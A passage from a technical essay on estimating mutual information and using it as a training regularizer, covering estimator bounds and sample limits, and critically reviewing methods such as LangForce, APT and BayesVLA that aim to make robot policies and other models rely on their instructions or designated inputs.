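I(X; Y) ≤ average of log₂ p(y | x) over true pairs − average of log₂ p(y | x) over shuffled pairs

For the answers about fruit, this is −0.469 + 1.737 = 1.268 bits. The true value is 0.531 bits, and the answer has only 1 bit of entropy, so the bound is valid but very loose. The excess, 0.737 bits, is the KL divergence in the reverse direction. It shrinks to zero as the variables become independent, so the bound is most accurate near independence, which is the goal of a designer who wants to remove information.

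In most applications p(y | x) is unknown and a network has to learn it, so CLUB is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. If a half-trained network assigns the usual colour a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.9, the formula gives 0.234 bits, well below the true 0.531. If the network's output doesn't depend on the question, the formula gives zero.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the learned version of CLUB is still an upper bound if the network's distribution is closer, in KL divergence, to the true pairs than to the shuffled ones. If it is not, the estimate's error is at most about as large as the network's own error. Both guarantees depend on the network predicting well. When CLUB is used as a regularizer, as in some reward models, the network has to keep adapting as the representation changes.

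| Estimator | Network to train | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (KSG) | none | either |
| Barber–Agakov | predicts one variable from the other | too low |
| MINE | scores pairs | either |
| InfoNCE | picks the right partner from a batch | too low, never above log K |
| CLUB, p(y \| x) known | none | too high |
| CLUB, p(y \| x) learned | predicts one variable from the other | either |

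### The rule of direction

A regularizer raises or lowers an estimate of mutual information, and the designer hopes that the true value will move in the same direction. Maximizing a lower bound is sound, because if training raises the bound to 3 bits, the true value is at least 3 bits. Minimizing an upper bound is also sound, because if training reduces the bound to 0.1 bits, the true value is at most 0.1 bits. But minimizing a lower bound doesn't ensure that the true value is small, since a lower bound of 0.1 bits allows any value from 0.1 bits upwards.

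Adversarial training, a common way to remove a sensitive attribute from a representation, minimizes a lower bound. One network predicts the attribute from the representation, and the model is trained to make those predictions fail. The predictor's success is the Barber–Agakov bound, which can fall to zero either because the attribute is gone or because this predictor cannot find it. For example, if the attribute is the exclusive-or of two random bits in the representation, a logistic regression gives a bound of zero even though the representation determines the attribute. Poole and colleagues note that several methods for making the parts of a representation independent also minimize lower bounds, and argue that these methods need an upper bound.

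Conditional information can be written as I(Y; D, O) − I(Y; O), but subtracting a lower bound on one term from a lower bound on the other gives a number that could be above or below the true value. Predicting D from Y and O, as described above, avoids the subtraction.

Even a sound lower bound holds only for data the critic has not memorized. Abdelaleem and colleagues trained critics on 256 pairs with a true mutual information of 4 bits. On the training pairs, the estimate kept climbing past 4 bits, with no sign in the curve that it had passed the true value. On held-out pairs, the estimate rose and then collapsed.

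### How much information a sample can prove

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples, if that bound must hold with 99% probability whatever the distribution. When N is 50 or more, the computed bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats, with a probability of at least 96%. For a million samples, that is 33 nats, or 47 bits. Guaranteeing 100 nats this way would take about 4 × 10²⁰ samples.

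The proof resembles the birthday problem. If N items are drawn from a collection much larger than N², they will probably all be different. The draw therefore looks the same whether the collection has a few times N² items or infinitely many. A collection of a few times N² items has an entropy of little more than 2 ln N, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. Because the draws look the same, a method that must not overstate the information in the smaller collection can't give a higher estimate for the larger one.

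The paper that introduced MINE claimed that a much smaller, polynomial number of samples was enough, but McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to a misapplied inequality in its proof. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the limit as a rule of thumb that a high-confidence lower bound needs a number of samples exponential in the mutual information.

The theorem does not rule out a good estimate that comes without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose one, which they call the *difference of entropies*. They train one network to predict X alone and another to predict X from Y, then subtract the second loss from the first. Each loss is too high by an unknown amount, so the difference can err either way. They compared it with other estimators on Gaussian data with 128 dimensions, using batches of 128:

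| True value (nats) | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

InfoNCE stops at 4.85 nats, the natural logarithm of 128. The comparison makes all the methods look better than they should, since McAllester and Stratos tuned each one to get as close as possible to the known answer. The new estimator also had the advantage of predicting with Gaussian distributions, the correct form for these data, but it did almost as well with a different form.

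On real text, the estimator gave about 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations. For shuffled pairs, where the true value is zero, it gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits. The visual information gain that Ge and colleagues measured is also a difference between two losses, so it too could be too high or too low.

### Variance and self-consistency

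A lower bound that is correct on average is of little use if single estimates are scattered far around that average. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that, even with a perfect critic, the variance of NWJ is at least

(e^I − 1) / n

where I is the true value in nats and n the number of shuffled pairs. MINE has the same minimum when n is large. With 128 shuffled pairs, the standard deviation is at least 0.22 nats when the true value is 2, about 1.1 when it is 5, and 13 when it is 10. In the last case the random error is larger than the quantity itself.

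Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, limits the critic's scores to a fixed range before averaging their exponentials. In one test, its variance was nearly a hundred times lower than NWJ's at a similar average error. But limiting the scores makes the average too small when high scores contribute much of it, so SMILE is no longer a lower bound on mutual information. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that it greatly overestimated a true value of 8 bits when given more data.

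The true mutual information between images is unknown, so Song and Ermon checked whether the estimates obeyed some of its basic properties. They used handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and paired each image with a copy that showed only its top rows. An estimator should give zero for unrelated images, the same value when a processed copy of the data is added, because processing creates no information, and twice the single-pair value for two independent pairs taken together.

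No estimator passed all three tests. InfoNCE, MINE and SMILE gave about the same value for two pairs as for one, except when the copies showed very few rows. The estimate from a method that models the probabilities of the images directly doubled almost exactly, but it was not zero for unrelated images. InfoNCE's estimate would be expected not to double near its limit, and Song and Ermon also suggest saturation as a possible cause. A reward that does not grow when the information doubles does not encourage a model to use the added information.

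### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers long tested estimators mainly on Gaussian data, where mutual information has a simple formula. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more varied set of distributions whose mutual information is also known. This set has become the standard benchmark. It contains 40 data sets of up to 50 dimensions, some with long tails or twisted into spirals. Applying a reversible transformation to either variable leaves their mutual information unchanged, so the true value is still known but is harder to estimate.

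*On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information Profiles* (2023) summarizes advice on choosing an estimator. Nearest-neighbour estimators are the best choice in low dimensions, and neural estimators are the best choice in high dimensions if only a few of the dimensions interact. For Gaussian data, a formula based on correlations beats both. The paper also reports tests of six estimators on samples of 5,000. On Gaussian data with 5 dimensions and a true value of 0.59 nats, their average estimates ranged from 0.54 to 0.60. With 50 dimensions and a true value of 1.62, they ranged from 0.62 to 1.87.

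Photographs have far more dimensions than that, but what two photographs have in common may be simple. Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024) used this in *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*. They trained networks to compress each variable to 8 numbers from which other networks could reconstruct both variables, then applied the nearest-neighbour method to the compressed data. By the data processing inequality, the compressed variables cannot share more information than the originals.

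With 2,000 samples, the estimates remained stable up to 5,000 dimensions, as long as only a few dimensions were correlated. In another test, the two variables shared 1 bit of mutual information through one correlated dimension each, and their other dimensions were noise. Gowri and colleagues counted how many samples, up to 10,000, each method needed to get within 0.1 bits. Nearest neighbours without compression failed from 13 dimensions on, MINE from 25 and InfoNCE from 37, while the compressed method never needed more than 4,000 samples. The compressed method lost its advantage when every dimension was correlated.

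One test built realistic data from pairs of labels with a known dependence by replacing each label with a random example of its class, such as a picture of a handwritten 0 or 1. The compression-based method's estimates came close to the known answers, which lay between 0 and 1 bit. On protein data with 1,024 dimensions and 4,402 samples, MINE and InfoNCE nearly always failed to detect any mutual information.

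### When high-dimensional estimates are accurate

Abdelaleem and colleagues evaluated neural estimators more favourably. They generated pairs of 500-dimensional variables from 10 hidden dimensions, with a true mutual information of 4 bits. InfoNCE and SMILE estimated this correctly from a few hundred samples, fewer than the number of dimensions. When the true value was 8 bits, InfoNCE's estimate stopped near its limit of 7 bits, but a version of SMILE with added noise and a penalty on the critic's internal representation stayed accurate.

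The estimates became less accurate as the number of hidden dimensions grew. With 100 dimensions instead of 10, they captured only part of the 4 bits, even with about 100,000 samples. With 500, they stayed far below the true value. The total information was the same in each case, but it was spread over more dimensions, so each one contributed a weaker signal.

Differences in the data probably explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and InfoNCE's failure at 37 dimensions in Gowri and colleagues' test. In the 500-dimensional data, every dimension was a function of the same 10 hidden ones, so the shared signal was spread across all 500. In Gowri and colleagues' data, the signal was in a single dimension, and the rest were unrelated noise that a critic could fit as if it were signal. A photograph in which one small object determines the answer is more like the second case.

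Abdelaleem and colleagues also provide a way to check an estimate when the answer is unknown:

1. Stop training the critic when the estimate on held-out data peaks, and record the estimate on the training data at that point.
2. Repeat this with larger critics until the estimate stops rising.
3. Divide the data into 2, 3 and up to 10 equal parts, and estimate the mutual information from each part.
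4. If the estimate changes in a straight line with the number of parts, extend the line to an infinitely large sample. If it doesn't, report that the estimate has failed.

They tried this on 16,384 pairs of distorted handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The two pictures in a pair shared only the digit they showed, so the true mutual information was log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The estimate was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. With fewer than about 4,000 pairs, it would have been too low. On the benchmark's 50-dimensional Gaussian data, the procedure gave 1.60 ± 0.03 nats against a true value of 1.62, while plain InfoNCE gave 1.40.

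Mutual information was harder to estimate for small colour photographs, which have 3,072 numbers each. When the critic was trained from scratch, the estimates were still rising at about 100,000 samples. When it started from a network already trained to recognize such photographs, they levelled off quickly, at about 3 bits for photographs from 10 classes and 4 bits for 100 classes. Abdelaleem and colleagues attribute the gap between 4 bits and the maximum of 6.6 to the similarity of many of the 100 classes. That is plausible, but there is no independent value to confirm the estimate. They also warn that an estimate can pass the check and still be wrong if the critic is too limited or its training is unstable.

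Some newer estimators use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into data step by step. These estimators have no built-in limit like InfoNCE's. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) tested one of them alongside nearest-neighbour and critic-based methods, on synthetic data and on images with known mutual information. Each type beat the others on some problems, contrary to the common assumption that estimators needing the most computation are always the best. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that the newer methods fail or become unreliable when there are fewer samples than dimensions.

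### Whether a regularizer needs an accurate value

Errors in the estimate may matter less if it is used only to train a model. Training follows the gradient of the estimate, so an estimate that is always 5 bits too low, or half the true value, would still push the model in the right direction. Poole and colleagues suggest that gradients may be easier to estimate than values. The Barber–Agakov bound is a clear example, since it contains a constant that doesn't affect the gradient. Song and Ermon accept that an estimate off by a constant factor would still be useful.

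But the errors of real estimators are seldom constant. Poole and colleagues compared estimated gradients with the true ones in a Gaussian problem where both can be calculated. InfoNCE-like estimators had the most accurate gradients when the batch and the mutual information were small, and NWJ-like ones when both were large, so a designer can't assume any one estimator's gradient is accurate. The comparison also used perfect critics, which nobody has in practice. Song and Ermon conclude from the failed consistency tests that training on these estimates may have little to do with optimizing mutual information, even when it produces good models.

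The objection is strongest when the designated input is simple and the designer wants the model to use it more. The 75 robot instructions in Xu and colleagues' data carry at most 6.2 bits, which is below InfoNCE's limit with a batch of 128. A classifier that guesses the instruction gives a Barber–Agakov bound whose gradient can be computed without estimating any entropy. The main difficulty in this case is the data. If one demonstration in a hundred has an unexpected instruction, 28% of batches of 128 contain none, and a policy that follows the instruction looks the same on those batches as one that follows the scene. A better estimator doesn't help with this, although averaging over many batches does.

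With long texts, the gradient also becomes too small to be useful. McAllester and Stratos estimated the mutual information between related news articles at 120 bits, but an InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed 7 bits with a batch of 128, or 10 bits with a batch of 1,024. A critic can probably pick the right article out of 128 random ones by its topic alone. Once it does so with confidence, the estimate is at its maximum and its gradient is close to zero, so a model that already conveys the topic gets little further training to convey the details.

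Removing information is harder, because the designer needs to know that little is left, and a gradient can't show that. The gradient from an adversarial predictor disappears when the predictor fails, whether or not the information is gone. This problem is manageable for an attribute with two values, which has at most 1 bit of entropy, so the sample-size limit is irrelevant. A researcher can train several strong new predictors on the finished representation, and if they all fail to recover the attribute, that is good evidence, though not proof, that little information about it is left. For a long text or another high-dimensional variable, an estimate near zero is much weaker evidence, since MINE and InfoNCE also gave values near zero for protein data that shared up to 1 bit of information.

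## Rewarding information between the output and the designated input

A designer who wants a robot to follow instructions can reward its policy in two ways. One is to train a second network to predict the instruction from the scene and the robot's action, and lower the policy's loss when the prediction is good. The other is to compare the action's probability with and without the instruction, and lower the loss when the instruction makes the action more probable.

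### Two ways to write one reward

Both methods reward the same quantity. Write y for the output, d for the designated input and o for the other inputs. The pointwise mutual information of y and d, given o, is

log₂ [p(y | d, o) / p(y | o)] = log₂ [p(d | y, o) / p(d | o)]

The left side compares the output's probability with and without the designated input. The right side measures how much the output helps in guessing the designated input. The two sides are equal because p(y | d, o) × p(d | o) and p(d | y, o) × p(y | o) are both the probability of y and d together, given o.

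Suppose "open the drawer" and "close the drawer" are equally common instructions in some scene, and a policy does as told 90% of the time. When it is told to open the drawer and does, the action has probability 0.9 given the instruction and 0.5 without it, so the reward is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. An observer who sees the policy open the drawer raises the probability that the instruction was "open the drawer" from 0.5 to 0.9, which is also a gain of 0.85 bits.

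The choice between the two methods depends on which is easier to compute. A language model can calculate the probability of its output with the designated input left out. A robot policy that generates movements from random noise doesn't directly provide such a probability, so it is easier to train a second network to guess the instruction from the movements. This network gives a Barber–Agakov bound, which is safe to maximize because it is a lower bound on the mutual information.

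The training data still limits both versions. In the earlier drawer data, a perfect policy averages a reward of 0.081 bits, and about four fifths of that comes from the 1% of demonstrations with an unusual instruction.

### Early uses

Chen, Duan and colleagues used the guessing version in 2016 for *InfoGAN*, an image generator. Such generators turn random numbers into pictures, and ordinary training lets them ignore any of the numbers. The researchers set aside a few numbers as a code, trained a second network to recover the code from the picture, and rewarded the generator when the recovery succeeded. On handwritten digits, a code with ten values came to control which digit appeared, and two continuous codes controlled its slant and width. Unlike a robot's instruction, which depends on the scene, the code was random and could not be predicted from any other input, so the reward could reach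 the code's full entropy.

The same year, Li, Galley and colleagues used the ratio in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. Chatbots of the time often replied "I don't know", which is a likely reply to almost any message. The researchers scored each candidate reply by its log-probability given the message, minus its weighted log-probability without the message. They used this score only to choose replies and left the chatbot's training unchanged. The subtraction also favoured ungrammatical replies, which are improbable even without the message, so they applied it only to the first few words.

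Cao and Xu moved the reward into training, applying it to neighbouring sentences in a language model. They first trained the model on an ordinary prediction task, telling a true next sentence from a random one, and later added a direct reward for information between sentences to which the model assigns high probability. On news text, the estimated information between distant stretches of generated text was 0.25 nats without either step, 0.47 with the first and 0.48 with both, compared with 1.18 for real text, so nearly all the gain came from the prediction task. On Wikipedia text, the figures in the same order were 0.76, 0.88, 1.01 and 2.14.

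### LangForce and its pilot experiments

LangForce (Lian et al., ICML 2026) applies the idea to robot policies. In these policies, a pretrained vision-language model processes the image and the instruction, and a second network, the action head, turns the model's internal states into movements.

The pilot experiments compared an ordinary policy with one trained without instructions. They used three simulated benchmarks: RoboCasa, with 24 household tasks; LIBERO, whose Goal set has several tasks in the same scene; and SimplerEnv, which tests policies trained on recordings of real robots.

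| | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Success on RoboCasa | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| Success on LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |
| Training loss on the real-robot recordings | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Success on SimplerEnv, after training on those recordings | near 0% | 55.2% |

On RoboCasa, with 50 trials per task, the difference is small enough to be chance. The scene alone is nearly enough there.

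The SimplerEnv failure, which Lian and colleagues call the key evidence that policies learn a vision shortcut, is better evidence that the ordinary policy used its instructions. If it had learned to ignore them, it should have failed like the policy that never had any, but it succeeded in 55.2% of trials. The instructions also cut the training loss by more than a third, so the conditional information in these recordings is not close to zero. The pilot experiments show that some data sets permit the shortcut, but not how much an ordinary policy relies on it.

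### The two branches and the loss

LangForce runs the vision-language model twice on each example. The model reads its input in order, and each position can draw only on the positions before it. Lian and colleagues add 64 trainable positions, which they call latent action queries, and pass only the internal states of these queries to the action head. The place of the queries in the sequence therefore decides what the action head can know:

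- *Vision-only branch:* picture, queries, instruction. The queries come before the instruction, so their states depend on the picture alone.
- *Full branch:* picture, instruction, queries. The states depend on both.

The action head learns from both branches. It learns the direction in which to move random numbers to reach the demonstrated movement, and its loss is the squared error in that direction. In the vision-only branch, this loss updates only the action head, so that the vision-language model does not learn the shortcut from it. Only the full branch runs when the robot is working, so the method adds no computation after training.

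The reward is a difference between two log-probabilities of the instruction's words:

ratio term = log p(instruction | picture, vision-only queries) − log p(instruction | picture)

The model calculates the left-hand probability in the vision-only branch, where the instruction follows the queries, and the right-hand one in the full branch, where it follows the picture directly. The whole loss is

0.7 × action loss in the full branch + 0.3 × action loss in the vision-only branch − 0.1 × ratio term

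A model could raise the ratio by lowering the baseline, p(instruction | picture). If both probabilities are 0.5, the ratio term is zero. If only the baseline falls to 0.25, the term rises to 1 bit although the model has learned nothing. Lian and colleagues prevent this with a stop-gradient, which makes training treat the baseline as a fixed number.

### Results in simulation and on real robots

On SimplerEnv, Lian and colleagues also tested versions with some of the parts missing:

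| Policy | Success on SimplerEnv |
|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 55.2% |
| Ordinary policy, also trained to predict the instruction from the picture | 56.9% |
| Queries added, one branch | 57.5% |
| Both branches, no ratio term | 61.3% |
| Both branches and ratio term, no action loss in the vision-only branch | 63.3% |
| Full LangForce | 66.5% |

LangForce gains 11.3 points, of which 2.3 come from the queries, 3.8 from the second branch and 5.2 from the ratio term. The ordinary policy's scores on the four tasks are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests 24 trials per task, compared with 480 for LangForce. An average from so few trials has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the total gain is less certain than it looks.

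The 5.2-point gain is better supported, because the versions with and without the ratio term both seem to have had 480 trials per task. But tripling the term's weight from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers success to 61.6%, almost the same as without the term. Lian and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so some of this rise and fall could be noise.

On RoboCasa, LangForce succeeded in 52.6% of trials, against 47.8% for the ordinary policy. If the gain came from better use of the instruction, it should be largest on the tasks where the instruction matters most. The instruction matters when moving an object from a plate, where the ordinary policy scored 58.5% and the vision-only policy 42.0%, but LangForce showed no gain there, also scoring 58.5%. When the object started on a tray, the vision-only policy scored higher than the ordinary one (44.8% against 39.2%), yet LangForce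 reached 47.2%. Tasks that start from a placemat fit the theory better, with 32.5% for the vision-only policy, 38.0% for the ordinary policy and 48.0% for LangForce. Each group has only 200 to 300 trials, but together they don't show the expected pattern.

The real-robot trials used one arm and simple pick-and-place tasks. Lian and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations each for green, blue and yellow blocks, and tested whether the robot could put the named block in a box:

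| | Ordinary policy | LangForce |
|---|---|---|
| One block of a familiar colour | 21/30 | 25/30 |
| Three blocks of familiar colours, in sequence | 9/30 | 14/30 |
| One red block, a colour absent from the demonstrations | 2/30 | 9/30 |
| One of four vegetables | 71/120 | 97/120 |

The vegetable result is too large to be due to chance, but the success rates don't distinguish trials in which the arm dropped the right vegetable from those in which it picked the wrong one. The demonstrations also had several coloured blocks in view, so the model couldn't infer the instruction from the scene alone, and ordinary training already encouraged the model to use it.

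### What the ratio term rewards

The ratio term is supposed to measure how much the action reveals about the instruction beyond what the picture reveals. This requires the left-hand probability to depend on an action that itself depends on the instruction. But that probability depends instead on the vision-only queries, whose states the model computes from the picture before it processes the instruction. These states therefore add no information about the instruction beyond what the picture provides, so the ratio term would always be zero if the probabilities were exact.

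Lian and colleagues treat these query states as a stand-in for the action. At best, the states represent what the robot would do without an instruction. The term includes neither the demonstrated action nor the full branch's action.

The stop-gradient then removes the baseline from training, since a fixed number has no gradient. The remaining term trains the model to predict the instruction from the picture through the queries. This is close to the extra loss in the second row of the SimplerEnv table. Lian and colleagues tried that loss as a control and warn that it can sharpen the vision shortcut.

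The published code matches this reading. In *LangForce.py*, Yu and Ye (2025) place the queries between the picture and the instruction and block the gradient through the full branch's word predictions. Lian and colleagues' training command for their released model specifies the same version, LangForceV5. By default, the code also shrinks the term for examples where the picture predicts the instruction poorly, even though these ambiguous scenes are the only ones where an action could reveal much about the instruction. The paper doesn't mention this step.

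Lian and colleagues also report that, on LIBERO Goal, LangForce's loss when predicting the instruction from the picture was 9.47 nats per token (a word or piece of a word), against 8.51 for the ordinary policy. They take the higher loss as a sign that LangForce preserves the scene's real ambiguity. But LIBERO Goal has only ten tasks, so the uncertainty about a whole instruction is at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Nearly all of both figures must be error in predicting the words.

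This doesn't rule out a real gain of 5.2 points. Predicting instructions through the queries may train those positions to hold information in a form that the full branch can use. It may also help the vision-language model retain its language ability. After robot training, the ordinary policy's language model answered a mathematics question with gibberish, while LangForce's solved it. The control that predicted instructions directly did worse, answering a general question with a command to pick up broccoli. But that control also lacked the queries and the second branch, so it differs from LangForce in three ways.

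A fairer test would add the plain instruction-prediction loss to the two-branch model that scored 61.3%. If success rose to about 66.5%, the gain would come from predicting instructions rather than from mutual information between instruction and action. A second test would shuffle the ratio term's values among the examples.

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ASTERISM*, ran a shuffled control for a related method. Their models answer questions about several images and often rely on just one. During reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the method compares each token's log-probability given all the images with its log-probability given only the most helpful image. Tokens with a large difference receive more credit when the answer is right and more blame when it is wrong. One model's score on questions that need more than one image rose from 40.7 to 46.7, compared with 41.7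 under ordinary reinforcement learning. When the differences were shuffled among tokens, the score was 41.3, so the gain depended on the images. Unlike LangForce's ratio term, this comparison gives the model the designated input on one side and withholds it on the other.

LangForce's term is hard to repair. The full branch's queries already have access to the instruction, so a model could copy the instruction into the queries whether or not the action head used it. Comparing the demonstrated action's probability in the two branches doesn't help either. Once the stop-gradient fixes the vision-only probability, the remaining term rewards the policy for predicting the demonstrated action from the image and the instruction, as ordinary training already does. To add something new, a reward has to be computed on actions that the policy itself generates, preferably under instructions that the scene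 doesn't suggest.

### New instructions in a familiar scene

The most direct evidence about LangForce comes from a competing group, Xu and colleagues, who tested it in *APT* on LIBERO-PRO, a modified set of the LIBERO tasks. One version of each task moves the objects but keeps the instruction, and the other keeps the scene but changes the instruction to name a different object in it. The table gives success rates averaged over four sets of tasks, with π0.5, a widely used policy, for comparison.

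| Policy | Objects moved | Different object named |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT | 27% | 28% |

LangForce responds to new instructions much more often than π0.5. The comparison doesn't show that the ratio term causes this, because the two policies also use different vision-language models and training data, and the table doesn't include LangForce without the term.

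The drop when objects move may reflect a problem with the reward itself. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce ties the action so tightly to the instruction that it suppresses visual cues. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a mechanism that would produce the same result. An instruction can affect the arm by helping the policy find the named object in the picture, or by triggering a familiar movement regardless of where the object is now. Contrasting the full instruction with no instruction strengthens both effects. The paper's method separates them while the robot is acting, amplifying the effect that works through the picture and suppressing the other. Conditional mutual information can't distinguish the two, since a policy that performs one memorized movement per instruction can earn the maximum reward.

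### Changing the order of training

Bayes' rule also suggests a different remedy. It splits the policy into two factors:

p(action | scene, instruction) ∝ p(action | scene) × p(instruction | scene, action)

The left factor describes what a robot might sensibly do in the scene, and the right factor describes how well each action fits the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) uses this split to describe the vision shortcut, in which the instruction has too little influence to shift the policy away from what the scene suggests. In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu and colleagues introduced BayesVLA, which trains the factors one after the other. They first train a vision-only model on half of the data. They then freeze its visual part and use the other half to train new layers that take the instruction as input, so any further improvement has to come mainly from those layers.

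In simulated pick-and-place trials, BayesVLA succeeded 84% of the time with familiar objects and 56% with unfamiliar ones, compared with 48% and 38% for π0.5. Part of this lead comes from a pretrained model that proposes ways to grasp objects. Without that model, BayesVLA did slightly worse than π0.5, but removing the two-stage training as well lowered success much further.

Xu and colleagues misapply the data processing inequality when they argue that the instruction cannot add more information about the action when the frozen visual features are known than when the whole picture is known. The inequality means that processing the instruction or the action cannot increase the information they share, but it does not cover processing the picture, which is the variable already known. If the features lose the detail that gives away the task, the instruction adds more information about the action.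 That would help BayesVLA, but its vision-only stage learns to predict actions, which favours keeping that detail. When LIBERO-PRO instructions named a different object, BayesVLA succeeded in only 10% of trials on the one set it was tested on, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the small variety of instructions in the training data.

APT keeps the two stages but freezes nothing in the second. According to the paper, an action head that starts from random values quickly learns the vision shortcut and sends noisy gradients back into the vision-language model, which then loses some of its ability to understand language. APT therefore uses the first stage to train the action head on images and actions alone, with the vision-language model frozen, and adds the instructions in the second.

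The comparison with ordinary joint training is better controlled than BayesVLA's, because both versions use the same design and only robot data. Pretraining the action head raised success from 88% to 98% with familiar objects and from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar ones. On a real robot with unfamiliar objects, containers and surroundings, APT succeeded in 28 of 40 trials and π0.5 in 16.

Damage to the vision-language model can't be the whole explanation. Blocking the harmful gradients without pretraining the action head gave 58% on unfamiliar objects, hardly better than joint training's 56%. The pretraining adds no information to the demonstrations, but it seems to make more of their information usable by the policy. *LA4VLA* (2026) pretrains in the opposite way, on instructions and actions without pictures, so that the policy can't learn a visual shortcut at that stage.

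### Collecting ambiguous scenes

Lian and colleagues regard better data as the fundamental solution. They recommend recording demonstrations in scenes that allow several tasks, so that a policy has to read the instruction to know which to perform. Such data raises the limit on conditional information, which no loss term can do. Their results support this advice. On the ambiguous scenes of LIBERO Goal, the ordinary policy already scored 97.4%, and LangForce raised that only to 99.4%.

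They defend the regularizer as a way to get more from existing recordings, which would be expensive to replace or relabel. They also expect some shortcuts to persist in broader data, wherever a local detail of the scene still predicts the task. When recordings can't be replaced, another option is to weaken the influence of such details during training. *When Listening Becomes Easier* does this by scrubbing visual cues.

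## Limiting the information that reaches the output by other routes

Removing visual cues limits what a policy can learn from the scene, but someone has to decide which cues to remove. A regularizer can limit an unwanted input without anyone making that choice. The designer passes the unwanted input through a representation that can carry only limited information, and leaves the designated input unrestricted. To answer correctly, the model then has to get whatever that representation can't supply from the designated input.

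The chain rule makes the argument exact. Let A be the correct answer, D the designated input, O the other inputs, and Z a representation that the model computes from O alone. Together, D and Z provide I(A; Z) + I(A; D | Z) about the answer. By the data processing inequality, I(A; Z) cannot exceed I(O; Z), so

I(A; D | Z) ≥ I(A; D, Z) − I(O; Z)

If accurate answers require 5 bits and Z carries only 2 bits about O, at least 3 bits have to come from D. But if Z can carry 5 bits, it could contain the whole answer, so none are guaranteed to come from D.

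### The variational information bottleneck

An information bottleneck rewards a representation for information about the label and charges it for information about the input X:

maximize I(Z; A) − β · I(Z; X)

where β is the price of a bit. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, made this objective trainable in a neural network by replacing each term with a bound:

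1. An encoder network reads the input x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the representation.
2. The model draws each number as z = μ + σε, where ε is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).
3. A second network predicts the label from z. Its loss gives a Barber–Agakov lower bound on I(Z; A).
4. A penalty measures the KL divergence between the distribution of z for this input and a fixed distribution r, usually the standard normal.

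The loss to minimize is therefore

average of ln (1 / q(a | z)) + β · average of D(p(z | x) ‖ r(z))

The noise is essential because a single number with enough decimal places could otherwise encode an entire picture. The noise keeps the second network from reliably distinguishing two inputs whose means lie close together.

The penalty limits information because r is the same for every input. If the encoder outputs r regardless of x, the penalty is zero and z contains no information about x. Because the encoder's noise has a known distribution, the average penalty is an upper bound on I(Z; X), so minimizing the penalty lowers the limit on I(Z; X).

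When z is a single number, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats. Suppose the encoder sends a yes or a no by setting μ to 0.9 or −0.9, with σ at 0.4. The sign of z then gives the correct answer 98.8% of the time. The penalty is 0.90 nats, or 1.3 bits, although the message contains at most 1 bit.

Alemi and colleagues found that a classifier needs very little information about an image. On ImageNet, a set of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, their model got 80.1% right with about 45 bits per photograph. Without the penalty on information, it used more than 10,000 bits and got 78.9% right. On handwritten digits, the error rate rose sharply once the representation held less than log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits, the minimum needed to distinguish ten digits.

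An information bottleneck on the whole input, as in the reward model InfoRM, doesn't favour the designated part of that input, and can even favour a shortcut that predicts the label using few bits. To make a model use the designated input, the designer has to put the bottleneck on the other inputs alone.

### Memorization in meta-learning

*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) applied this strategy to meta-learning, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. For each task, the model gets a few labelled examples, which are the designated input, and a new input to label. If the new input alone is enough to determine the right label on every training task, the model can ignore the examples.

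Yin and colleagues ran one test on computer-rendered pictures of 65 objects, such as sofas and aeroplanes. The model was given 15 pictures of an object, each labelled with its rotation from a reference pose, and had to estimate the rotation in new pictures. Each object had its own reference pose, so the model could work out an unfamiliar object's reference pose only from the labelled examples. But with just 50 training objects, it could memorize the reference pose of each, recognize the object in a new picture, and estimate the rotation without using the examples. They also describe a medical version of the problem, in which a system for suggesting prescriptions memorizes its training patients and ignores the medical history of new ones.

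They define *complete memorization* as

I(Y; D | O, θ) = 0

where Y is the model's output, D the examples, O the new input and θ the model's weights. Memorization does harm when the true answer depends strongly on the examples but the output doesn't.

On the training tasks, each picture identifies its object and so determines the right rotation. If a model always gives the right rotation, the conditional mutual information between its output and the examples is zero, whether it memorized the reference poses or worked them out from the examples. An experimenter has to try new objects or withhold the examples to tell the two models apart.

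### Penalizing activations or weights

Directly rewarding information from the examples would require averaging the probability of each output over every possible set of examples, which is intractable. Yin and colleagues instead tried two penalties on the information that reaches the output by other routes.

The first regularizer applies to *activations* and places a variational bottleneck between the new input, an image, and the prediction. The model encodes the image as a noisy representation, and the training loss penalizes the divergence of its distribution from a standard normal.

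The second, on *weights*, treats the network's weights as another source of information, because that is where a model keeps memorized poses. Each weight becomes a random number with a trainable mean and standard deviation, and the loss becomes

task loss + β · D(q(θ) ‖ r(θ))

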